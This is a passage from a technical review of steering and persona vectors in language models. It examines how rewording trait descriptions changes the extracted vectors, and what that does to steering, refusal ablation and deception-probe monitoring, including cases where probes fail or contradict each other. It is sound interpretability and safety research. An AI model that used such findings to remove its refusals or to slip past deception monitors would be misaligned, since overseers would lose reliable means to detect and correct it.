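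Some researchers write the instructions themselves. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) contrasts "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline". Such short prompts limit stray detail, but one assigns a role while the other forbids an action, so the vector may partly represent playing a role.

Each of Zeng and colleagues' 53 descriptions has a clause that starts with "Low:" and defines the low end of the trait. A well-chosen clause can keep a related behaviour out of the vector. Their description of excessive validation defines the high end as affirming a user's feelings and choices so much that the model avoids any challenge. At the low end, the model still validates feelings but separates them from the user's conclusions. Because both ends include some validation, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. A one-line definition might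 lead the prompt writer to contrast excessive validation with coldness, which would put warmth into the vector.

Some low clauses work differently. The low end of empathy is described as coldness, minimising distress or overly clinical replies. The resulting vector would separate good support from bad, and could include fluency or effort as well as empathy. Longer descriptions can also include consequences that are not part of the trait. Zeng and colleagues describe assertiveness as confidence with minimal hedging, then add that it may be "a known driver of hallucination". A prompt writer could respond to that remark by requesting confident falsehoods.

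Feng and colleagues define both poles of each Big Five dimension and extract a vector for each pole. "Outgoing" covers social energy and group activities, and "solitary" covers quiet reflection and recharging alone. But the prompt writer works from one pole at a time, so its prompts for suppressing "outgoing" may describe someone shy or unfriendly, though the definition of "solitary" includes neither trait. Still, the vectors for opposing poles have strongly negative cosines, so the two extractions largely agree on the axis between the poles.

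*Persona Non Grata* skips the second definition and reverses the high-pole vector to get the low pole, so the cosine between the two is −1 by construction. Feng and colleagues' steering results suggest that subtracting one pole's vector may not fully substitute for adding the other's. Subtracting their "dependable" vector lowered the dependability rating by about 25 points, while adding their "careless" vector raised the carelessness rating by 81, although the two ratings use different rubrics and the vectors may differ in length.

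None of these papers extracts the same trait in more than one of the four formats, so there is no direct evidence on which format gives the most stable vector.

### Studies of length and examples

No known study varies only the length of a trait definition or only the number of examples in it. Two experiments on other kinds of vector come close.

The closest study on length is *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), which used simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They looked for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that most helped a model do each task, then added up the average outputs of the top 20 to get what they call a function vector. Llama-3.1-405B wrote short task instructions of at most 16 tokens and long ones, most of which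 had up to 64 tokens and contained no examples.

Short and long instructions led to nearly the same top heads. Replacing instructions with ten worked examples changed the top heads much more. Of the 20 top heads, instructions and examples shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even within the shared heads, activations from short and long instructions were more alike than activations from instructions and examples.

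These results suggest that length matters little when the meaning stays fixed, but they do not apply directly to traits. A short instruction to name the capital specifies the task completely, whereas a longer definition of "evil" usually adds new aspects to the trait. Davidson and colleagues also kept only the five instructions that worked best for each task, which would have removed many whose meaning had changed. Two prompts can also use the same attention heads while producing somewhat different vectors.

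The most useful comparison for added examples comes from Braun and colleagues, who tested seven prompt types. They added five worked examples to a prompt that already had an instruction, then compared the vectors with and without the examples. The cosine was at least 0.61 when the answer was filled in, but at most 0.44 when it was not. A trait pipeline has no filled-in answers, so the higher figure may not apply to it.

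### A design that would separate them

A direct test would change one property of the description at a time and keep the trait, model, layer, questions, judge and rubric the same.

| Condition | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One sentence | None |
| Padded | About 100 words restating the same content | None |
| Detailed | About 100 words adding facets | None |
| With examples | One sentence | One, two or five matched pairs |
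| Neutral examples | One sentence | The same situations, with identical neutral replies on both sides |

Comparing the padded and detailed definitions would separate the effect of length on the vector from the effect of content. The neutral examples would show how much extra text changes the vector when it carries no information about the trait. In each matched pair, the example of the trait and the example of its opposite should share a situation and differ only in the reply.

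The number of examples also has to be separated from the choice of examples. Researchers could draw several random sets of each size from a large pool and compare the vectors from sets with no example in common. Suppose the model in effect averages over its examples, and each example adds a peculiarity of its own to a shared direction. If r is the squared length of one peculiarity divided by that of the shared part, two vectors from separate sets of k examples should have a cosine of

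1 / (1 + r/k)

With r = 1, the cosine would be 0.50 for one example, 0.67 for two and 0.83 for five. That pattern would fit Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that one story worked worse than several. If the cosine stayed flat as k grew, the examples would share a bias, such as a common topic or a single author's style, that more examples could not remove.

Each condition needs several complete extractions, each with new instructions, to measure the noise floor. Researchers should also run each condition in two versions, one with a prompt writer and one that pastes the description straight into the system prompt, as Kocielnik and colleagues did. A prompt writer may turn a 100-word description into the same instruction it would have written from one sentence. Without the pasted version, researchers could not tell whether the model is insensitive to length or never received the longer text.

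## Whether steering still works after the description changes

A new description can give a clearly different direction that steers about as well as the old one. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three "evil" vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet all three raised the evil score in OLMo. How well a new vector steers depends on what it shares with the old one and on how the rest of it affects the model's output.

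### Why two different vectors can steer equally well

For a small push, the change in a model's trait score is approximately

change in score ≈ α (g · v)

where g is a vector giving the score's sensitivity to each entry of the residual stream. Any part of v that is perpendicular to g leaves the score unchanged, however long it is.

The model of a shared part and a wording-specific part gives each wording the vector vᵢ = √ρ · s + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ, where ρ is the cosine between any two wordings' vectors. If the wording-specific parts are all perpendicular to g, every wording has the same effect:

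g · vᵢ = √ρ (g · s)

If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, each has √0.5, or 71%, of the effect of the shared direction alone. They steer equally well, and raising α by 41% makes up for the loss. With a cosine of 0.25, α has to double to make up for it. The push then includes a wording-specific part 1.7 times as long as the original push, which could make the text less coherent.

If the wording-specific parts also affect the output, the vectors are no longer interchangeable. The effect is then √ρ (g · s) + √(1 − ρ) (g · uᵢ), where g differs for each quantity a researcher might measure. The table gives invented figures for two vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Researcher A extracted one from a description of false agreement, and researcher B extracted the other from a description of flattery.

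| Score | Effect of s | Effect of u_A | Effect of u_B | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| False agreement | 20 | 10 | −10 | 21 | 7 |
| Flattery | 20 | −10 | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| Coherence | −5 | 0 | −15 | −4 | −14 |

Vector A mainly makes the model accept false claims, while vector B mainly makes it flatter the user and reduces coherence much more. A judge rating only overall sycophancy would score the two vectors the same.

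### Eleven directions for refusal

Experiments on refusal show both patterns in real models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 directions from different kinds of prompts that a model should not simply comply with, such as harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

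Steering with any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Without steering, both rates were 50% by design. The refusals differed between directions. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made Gemma stress that it is not human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

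Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds. This resembles the model of shared and specific parts, with the specific parts affecting style more than the refusal rate.

The refusal rates may exaggerate how alike the vectors are, because the rates were close to the maximum of 100%. A vector twice as strong as another would produce about the same rate if both made the model refuse nearly everything. The direction from incomplete requests did fail in another model, Qwen-7B, where it left the refusal rate at 50%, while the other ten raised it to at least 93%.

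The directions' effects also differed when the researchers removed them from the activations instead of adding them. In Qwen, removing a single direction stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals of harmful prompts. Removing a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompts stopped 87.1%. In Gemma, removing a single direction stopped at most 14.1%, but removing the mixed direction stopped 81.1%.

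Under the model of shared and specific parts, removing an activation's component along v leaves a share of 1 − cos²(v, s) of the s it contained. With ρ = 0.5, removing one wording's direction leaves half of the shared signal, while removing the average direction from 11 wordings leaves about 8%. Removing a trait this way is therefore more demanding than amplifying it, and gives a developer more reason to combine several descriptions.

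The number of directions that can control a behaviour also depends on the behaviour. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that a single direction could control refusals that come from safety training. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions from three extraction methods all worked. They also studied a more general kind of refusal. Much as a trait pipeline would, they told a model to either refuse or answer harmless questions and extracted directions from its responses. Even five of these directions at once did not reliably control this kind of refusal. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama-3.1-8B and made Qwen's text incoherent.

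Vectors can also share a component that has no effect on behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors extracted with different cues in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering with these vectors had no effect. In the formula, g · s would then be close to zero.

Overlap can be harmful when the vectors are meant for different traits. In Kuli's speech model, the directions for angry, happy and surprise nearly coincided, and steering with them did not produce the intended emotion. The direction for sad was more distinct, and steering with it worked. A high cosine similarity between the vectors from two wordings of "sycophantic" is therefore reassuring only if both vectors produce sycophancy.

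### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) claim in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors produce the same output, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which direction represents a trait.

Their proof starts from the model's logits for every possible next token. Let J be the matrix that describes how each logit responds to each entry of the residual stream. For a small push, the logits o change as follows:

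o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now suppose there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector leaves the logits unchanged, because

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

The vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. Its dimension is d − rank(J), where d is the number of entries in the residual stream and rank(J) is the number of independent directions that affect the logits. If the rank is below d, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect on the logits.

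Suppose a toy model has three activation entries and only the first two affect its output. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would steer it identically, although their cosine similarity is about 0.2. If two descriptions gave vectors that differed only in the third entry, changing the wording would not affect steering.

The algebra is correct, but J may not have a large null space in real models. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and current models have far more tokens than activation entries, so its rank can be as high as d, which would leave only the zero vector in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have a weak effect on the output, rather than no effect. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ has to be in the null space for every prompt on which the vectors are supposed to agree.

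Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space's size from activations rather than from J. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied noticeably. Depending on the layer, they found 57 to 63 such directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 among Qwen's 2,048. But 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have shown no variation regardless of the model's properties. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the null space estimated from activations matches the null space of J.

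The published percentages also contain an arithmetic error. Counts of 57 and 139 imply that 98.6% and 93.2% of the dimensions are empty, but the paper gives 94.3% and 86.1%, which come from dividing the counts by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

### Testing the claim with added vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they extracted a difference-of-means vector v from 50 prompt pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then added to v a random perpendicular vector of length 1 and compared the steered answers with those from v alone.

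They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Sampling noise alone would produce an average d of about 0.11 between two independent sets of 100 answers, so the random vectors had little or no detectable effect.

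That result would be unsurprising if the added vectors were short compared with v, whose length the paper does not report. If v has length 15, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine with v is 0.998, so the test compares two nearly identical vectors. If v has length 2.5, the cosine is 0.93. Both lengths are plausible, since Joad and colleagues steered with directions of length 1 at a strength of 2.5 in Llama-3-8B and 15 in Qwen-7B. Even 0.93 is well above the cosines below 0.5 that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found between forms of description.

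Some results also exceed the threshold. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average was 0.24 for politeness in Llama and between 0.27 and 0.29 for sentiment in the two models. In a further test across several kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so greater variance would lower d if the difference stayed the same.

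### Testing the claim with two extraction methods

The second experiment compared each difference-of-means vector with a PCA vector. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the steered answers differed by less than 0.27 in Cohen's d for every trait and model. Two of the ten differences in the answers exceeded 0.2, the paper's cutoff below which an effect is negligible.

In the most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the PCA and difference-of-means vectors had a cosine of −0.54 and d was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions can have equivalent effects. However, the sign of a PCA vector is arbitrary, because the line of greatest variation can be followed either way. Reversing the vector would change the cosine to +0.54 and, for small pushes, reverse its effect on sentiment. If it had clearly made answers more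 positive, it would now make them more negative and no longer match the effect of the difference-of-means vector.

A simpler explanation is that one or both vectors barely affected the trait score. The comparison shows how much the two sets of steered answers differed from each other, but not how much either differed from unsteered answers, so two vectors with no effect would pass the test. To show equivalence, researchers would have to fix the sign of the PCA vector, match the vectors' lengths and show that both move the trait score by a similar, substantial amount.

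### What happens to the logits

In the paper's appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested perpendicular vectors of the same length as v, which avoids the problem of short vectors. They measured how far the next-token logits moved in three comparisons. The table gives four of the ten results.

| Model and trait | No steering to v | v to v plus a perpendicular vector | v to a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
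| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

Across all ten results, adding a perpendicular vector moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering did. For formality in Qwen, the figure was 94%. These figures, shown in the middle column, would be close to zero if the perpendicular vectors were in the null space, so the two vectors are far from equivalent in their effect on the output.

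Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that the figures in the middle column are smaller than those in the last one. This follows largely from the design. The middle comparison adds a vector to v, while the last replaces v with a random vector, so it also includes the effect of losing v. If the two effects are perpendicular, the distance for formality in Qwen should be √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60, close to the measured 57.8.

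Trait scores can stay the same even when the logits change. A trait score has a single sensitivity vector g, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with it. Adding almost any random vector will therefore leave the score nearly unchanged, even if the null space is empty. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly compare the effect of the added vector to turbulence in a steady wind.

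But the random-vector test cannot show that the change caused by a new description is harmless. The difference between researcher A's and researcher B's vectors comes from text about flattery and false agreement, so it probably lies partly along directions that affect sycophancy.

### Vectors from early in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished chat model with vectors extracted early in pretraining, even though these had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final direction. This is better evidence that a low cosine need not prevent steering, because the researchers measured the change from unsteered answers. They could extract vectors for some traits after only 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining.

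They ruled out the possibility that any vector of the same length would steer the model. At five checkpoints, they replaced the real vectors with random ones of the same length, and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels of the trait-side and opposite-side responses. The controls' effects were near zero for most traits, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

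Vectors from later checkpoints had higher cosines with the final vector and a stronger steering effect. This fits the formula for a shared part, in which less overlap gives a weaker effect. The cosine therefore indicated how strong the steering was, but not whether it worked at all.

The pattern was different for "evil" in Apertus-8B. Its vectors changed less during pretraining than OLMo's, but those extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Steering strength may explain part of this, since the researchers used 0.3 for "evil" in that model and at least 0.5 for the other two traits. Training also changes the model, while rewording a description does not, so a cosine of 0.3 may have different consequences between checkpoints than between wordings.

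### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, that the part of a vector that points away from the trait helps determine how soon the trait appears and how quickly the text breaks down.

An axis is defined separately for each prompt, as the difference between the activation with an instruction to express a concept and the activation without that instruction. A steering vector has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it, which can point at different angles around the axis, as in a cylinder. Some angles help the concept appear, and others delay or suppress it, depending on which other concepts the vector brings in.

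To test this, they gradually shrank the perpendicular component while leaving the component along the axis unchanged. In Gemma-2B, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. If the perpendicular component had been in a null space, shrinking it would have changed nothing.

However, the result does not show that the perpendicular component has a special role. Shrinking it also shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector should steer less and do less damage. A single prompt's axis can also be a noisy estimate of the trait direction. Braun explains that for some behaviours the activation differences from individual pairs point in inconsistent directions, so the average vector matches each of them poorly. If the average vector had a cosine of 0.5 with a prompt's own axis, three quarters of its squared length would be perpendicular to that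 axis, and much of that perpendicular part could be the ordinary trait direction.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that the angle matters. For individual prompts, they optimised vectors to make the model produce a target sentence, and used them to define an axis and a plane perpendicular to it. They then tried pushes at different angles in that plane. In one example, moving along the axis made the target sentence steadily more likely at the best angle but less likely at the worst.

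Gao and colleagues also found that prompts with similar axes did not respond similarly to the same steering vector (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero). They argue that the best angle for a prompt cannot be predicted from its axis, because different combinations of concepts can add up to the same axis.

This suggests that vectors from two descriptions may have the same average effect but succeed on different prompts, as Braun found with seven types of extraction prompt. Researchers should therefore compare the vectors from the original and reworded descriptions on each prompt as well as on average. Gao and colleagues did not compare vectors from different descriptions, so their work does not show how often rewording changes the angle enough to affect steering.

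### When the rubric changes too

A new description usually changes the scoring as well as the vector. In their template, Wang and colleagues ask the prompt writer to produce an instruction pair, questions and a rubric "in one pass so they are mutually consistent". Their judge also receives the description. This is sensible for a single description, but the scores for two descriptions are not comparable, because each is judged by a different standard.

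Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, show that a steering vector's score can depend heavily on the test. They extracted vectors for 36 writing traits and scored each twice, first with the questions and judge used for extraction, then with summaries or emails and a different judge. The vectors for second-person narrative and for text structured with headers did much worse in the second test, while the vector for writing in the style of a tweet did much better. Because the task and the judge changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

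The solution is to score every vector under every rubric. The table shows three possible results for researchers A and B, with invented trait score increases.

| Case | Vector A, rubric A | Vector A, rubric B | Vector B, rubric A | Vector B, rubric B | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | The vectors produce different facets |
| 2 | 21 | 14 | 21 | 14 | Rubric B is stricter |
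| 3 | 21 | 21 | 14 | 14 | Vector B steers less |

If the researchers scored each vector only under its own rubric, they would get 21 and 21 in the first case and conclude that rewording had no effect. In the other two cases, they would get 21 and 14 and couldn't tell whether the lower score came from a stricter rubric or a weaker vector.

A measure from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) can make the comparison easier. They steer at several strengths and use the slope of the resulting scores as the vector's steerability. To test a vector in a new prompt setting, they divide its slope by that of a vector extracted in that setting. Researchers A and B could do the same with rubrics, dividing vector A's slope under rubric B by vector B's. Vector A's relative steerability would then be 0.33 in the first case, 1 in the second and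 1.5 in the third. The ratio is unreliable when the vector in the denominator barely changes the scores.

The grid needs no extra steered text, because both judges can score the same saved answers. Those answers should come from one set of questions that could prompt both flattery and false agreement. Unsteered answers also need a score under each rubric, since the stricter rubric may give them lower scores.

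The researchers should choose the layer and strength without using either rubric. Subbiah and colleagues chose the settings with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence at 75 or above. That method is reasonable for getting the best from one vector, but in a comparison of descriptions it would let each rubric influence the vector's strength before the test began. A and B could instead fix the layer, scale both vectors to the same length and compare them over a range of strengths, reporting coherence alongside the trait scores.

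## Whether monitoring still works after the description changes

Two sycophancy vectors that steer a model equally well may flag different conversations when used to monitor ordinary use. Monitoring involves projecting the model's activations onto a vector and flagging the conversations with the highest readouts. The flagged conversations may differ because a readout also depends on parts of the vector that have no effect on what the model writes.

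In the toy model from the null-space argument, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically because the third activation entry doesn't affect the output. For an activation a, however, their readouts are

s₁ = a₁  and  s₂ = (a₁ + 5a₃) / √26

If a₁ and a₃ vary independently and by the same amount, a₃ accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variance in the second readout. The second vector would be almost useless for monitoring the trait, even though it steers as well as the first.

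Part of a vector can also affect steering without changing which conversations rank highest. This happens when ordinary activations never vary along that part, so it adds the same amount to every readout.

### When two readouts agree

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the monitored activations, which records how much each entry varies across conversations and which entries vary together. The variance of the projection onto v is vᵀΣv, and the covariance of two projections is v₁ᵀΣv₂. The correlation between two readouts is therefore

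corr(s₁, s₂) = v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ · v₂ᵀΣv₂)

The correlation would equal the cosine similarity if activations varied equally in every direction, but they don't, so it can be much higher or lower. For example, the vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.866) have a cosine of 0.5. The table gives their correlation for two kinds of traffic, where diag(9, 1) means the two entries vary independently with variances of 9 and 1.

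| Σ | v₁ᵀΣv₂ | v₁ᵀΣv₁ | v₂ᵀΣv₂ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(9, 1) | 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 0.87 |
| diag(1, 9) | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 0.19 |

Suppose the first entry represents agreement with the user and the second represents warmth, which only B's description brought in. Conversations in a fact-checking service might differ mainly in whether the model accepts the user's claims, as in the first row, while those in a companionship app might differ mainly in warmth, as in the second row. The two descriptions would then be nearly interchangeable in the fact-checking service but not in the companionship app.

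Even a correlation of 0.87 leaves a lot of disagreement about extreme cases. If the readouts are normally distributed and researchers A and B each flag the top 1% of conversations, they would share about half of their flags in the first case and about 3% in the second.

Measurements on truth probes support the formula. A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, and a linear probe scores each activation by its position along one direction. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower AUC means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

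*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls the formula Mahalanobis cosine similarity and computes it with the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC when probes trained on one kind of data were tested on another. The ordinary cosine explained 56%, and as little as 1% in some conditions. The activations had 8,192 entries but effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions, so most of what the ordinary cosine compares had little effect on the ranking. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same strong linear relationship in eight conditions covering different models, layers and concepts.

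Those probes differed in their training data, not in the wording of a description, but the algebra is the same for any two directions. A and B could compute the correlation from saved activations without labelling any conversations. They would still need labels to find out whether either readout detects sycophancy, since two readouts can agree closely and both be wrong.

### Thresholds and zero points

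Readouts from two descriptions can have different averages and spreads even when they rank conversations in the same order. Suppose the average activation in the first row of the table is (2, 4). Readouts along v₁ then have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while those along v₂ have a mean of 4.46 and a standard deviation of 1.73. If the readouts are normally distributed, a threshold of 5 flags 16% of conversations with v₁ and 38% with v₂.

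The researchers can fix this by measuring each readout's mean and standard deviation on the same sample of traffic and setting the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. At one standard deviation, either vector flags 16% of conversations. The two vectors may still flag different conversations, because changing the threshold doesn't change how each vector ranks them.

A readout of zero means only that the activation is perpendicular to the vector, so the response is not necessarily neutral. The midpoint between the trait-side and opposite-side averages is a more sensible dividing line, but it also depends on the description. Replacing "honest" with "candid" as the opposite of "sycophantic" could move the midpoint even if the vector's direction stayed the same.

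To put traits on a common scale, Karny and colleagues had a language model write 50 system prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They divided positive readouts by the highest value and negative readouts by the size of the lowest, which gave every trait a range from −1 to 1 but left zero where it was. Their interface labels a chatbot "sycophantic" if the readout is above zero and "honest" if it is below, so a new description that shifted the readouts slightly could reverse the label.

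Shorter system prompts also produced larger readouts than longer ones with the same meaning. Karny and colleagues suggest this is because averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their readout uses only the last token, so the cause is probably something else. A monitoring threshold set on short prompts could miss the same trait in long ones.

In their test of graded trait levels, which used a single description of each trait, the intended level explained only 56% to 57% of the variation in the readouts for sycophancy and encouragement, less than for empathy or toxicity. Each trait had 25 test prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for a value of 56% runs from roughly 25% to 78%. A test of this size could detect a difference between two descriptions of sycophancy only if one worked far better than the other.

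The figures may also be somewhat optimistic. Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average result on these same prompts, and versions of Claude Haiku wrote both the test prompts and the instructions for extraction.

### Trait scores under reworded instructions

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether activation-based scores stay the same when the prompts behind them change. Their method, persona-vector neutrality interpolation (PVNI), scores a model's normal behaviour on each Big Five trait. It uses the model's average activations under instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and a neutral prompt. If v is the usual difference of means and h⁰ is an activation under the neutral prompt, the method first computes

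w = (mean(h⁰) − mean(h⁻)) · v / ‖v‖²

A w of 0 places normal behaviour at the trait-avoiding end of the direction, and a w of 1 places it at the trait-showing end. Ma and colleagues cut off values outside this range. A judge model then rates the responses at both ends from 0 to 100. If the average ratings are J⁻ and J⁺, the final score is

score = J⁻ + w(J⁺ − J⁻)

For example, if the model averages 20 when avoiding the trait and 80 when showing it, a w of 0.4 gives a score of 44.

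Ma and colleagues made ten sets of prompts by replacing the questions and another ten by rewriting the positive and negative instructions. Rewriting the instructions is closer to rewording a description, but they did not reword a trait definition. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten sets with rewritten instructions and, for comparison, scores from a judge model that rated free-form answers directly.

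| Trait | Qwen-2.5-7B, judge | Qwen-2.5-7B, PVNI | Llama-3-8B, judge | Llama-3-8B, PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.6 ± 0.7 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 96.3 ± 1.4 | 94.1 ± 0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 90.1 ± 1.6 | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 97.6 ± 1.1 | 86.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extraversion | 59.2 ± 9.8 | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 39.4 ± 3.2 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |
| Agreeableness | 93.0 ± 0.5 | 93.6 ± 0.4 | 95.2 ± 0.4 | 95.8 ± 0.3 |
| Neuroticism | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 36.2 ± 0.6 | 12.2 ± 2.2 | 32.0 ± 0.9 |

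PVNI varied less than the judge's ratings for every trait, and the gap was largest for extraversion in Qwen. New questions had a somewhat larger effect than new instructions, giving extraversion a standard deviation of 2.5 under PVNI and 15.3 under the judge.

This is encouraging for computing one average trait score per model, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring because PVNI averages the neutral activations over many inputs before scoring them. Two vectors could give the same score for that average and still rank individual conversations differently.

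The method also resets its scale for every set of prompts, which hides changes in the raw readout. Ma and colleagues compared Chinese and English versions of the instructions in Qwen. For agreeableness, J⁻ was 85.6 in Chinese and 80.5 in English, but the final scores were almost the same, at 93.2 and 93.4. Working backwards from the reported averages gives a w of about 0.61 in Chinese and 0.72 in English. The model's normal behaviour therefore had a different position along the direction in each language, and the new judge ratings offset the difference. A monitor with a fixed cutoff of 0.65 would have placed the same model below the cutoff in Chinese and above it in English.

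The judge ratings also limit how far a score can move. With the Chinese instructions, the agreeableness score had to be between 85.6 and 98.0, because w is always between 0 and 1. Some of the small standard deviations reflect this narrow range.

A score can be stable but inaccurate. For Llama, PVNI scored neuroticism at 32, while the judge rated the model's answers at 12. The interpolation assumes that the judge's rating rises evenly along the direction. The gap could arise because that assumption is wrong or because the judge made errors.

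### Deception probes from different instruction pairs

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested instruction pairs much more extensively in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, training about 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. Each training example combined a factual statement with a system prompt that called for either honesty or deception. The researchers supplied the statement as the model's answer, so the two sides of each pair differed only in the instruction. This isolates one way that wording affects a direction, through the instruction that remains in the context.

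The researchers varied the instruction pair, the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUC each explained. They then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instruction pair clearly matters most here, but the 70.6% includes more than the effect of wording. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 16 pairs for different kinds of deception, such as white lies and concealment, and seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. Another 34 pairs phrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways, from "Always tell the truth" to whole paragraphs. A probe that separates jokes from plain answers should be poor at detecting deception,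 so including such pairs raises the share that the instruction explains. The percentages also depend on the range of options tested, and the Gemma analysis included only three layers.

The researchers also measured correlations between the probes' scores on the test responses, the quantity the readout formula describes. Six of the deception probes, including those for white lies and exaggeration, had an average correlation of 0.85 with each other. Another six, including those for overt lies and concealment, averaged only 0.53.

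One pair of probes comes close to a paraphrase test. The deceptive instruction for "counterfeit" is "Make up fake sources or evidence to support your claims", and the one for "forgery" is "Fabricate details or evidence to make your answer seem more credible". The two instructions are nearly the same, but the forgery probe was grouped with white lies, while the counterfeit probe matched no group. The honest instructions may explain the difference. In the counterfeit pair, the model should cite only real sources, and in the forgery pair, it should admit when it cannot verify a claim. If so, the description of the honest behavior affected the readout more than the description of the deceptive one.

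The best instruction pair also depended on the responses being monitored. On ten test datasets, a probe from a standard honest/deceptive pair had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best deception type for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain came on a dataset in which models lie about well-known facts under pressure. The standard probe scored 0.374 on this dataset, worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

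Choosing the best probe after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. When the researchers chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for the 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three for only eight. The match between description and traffic therefore affects performance, but a description's name does not reliably indicate which probe will work best.

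### A perfect validation score can mislead

Two descriptions can give readouts that both pass validation but contradict each other in use. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which Llama-3.1-8B received a secret value, 0 or 1, and was told to report it truthfully to an ally and lie about it to a rival. Jayabahu worded the instruction about rivals in 15 ways, trained probes to read the true value from conversations with allies, and tested them on conversations with rivals.

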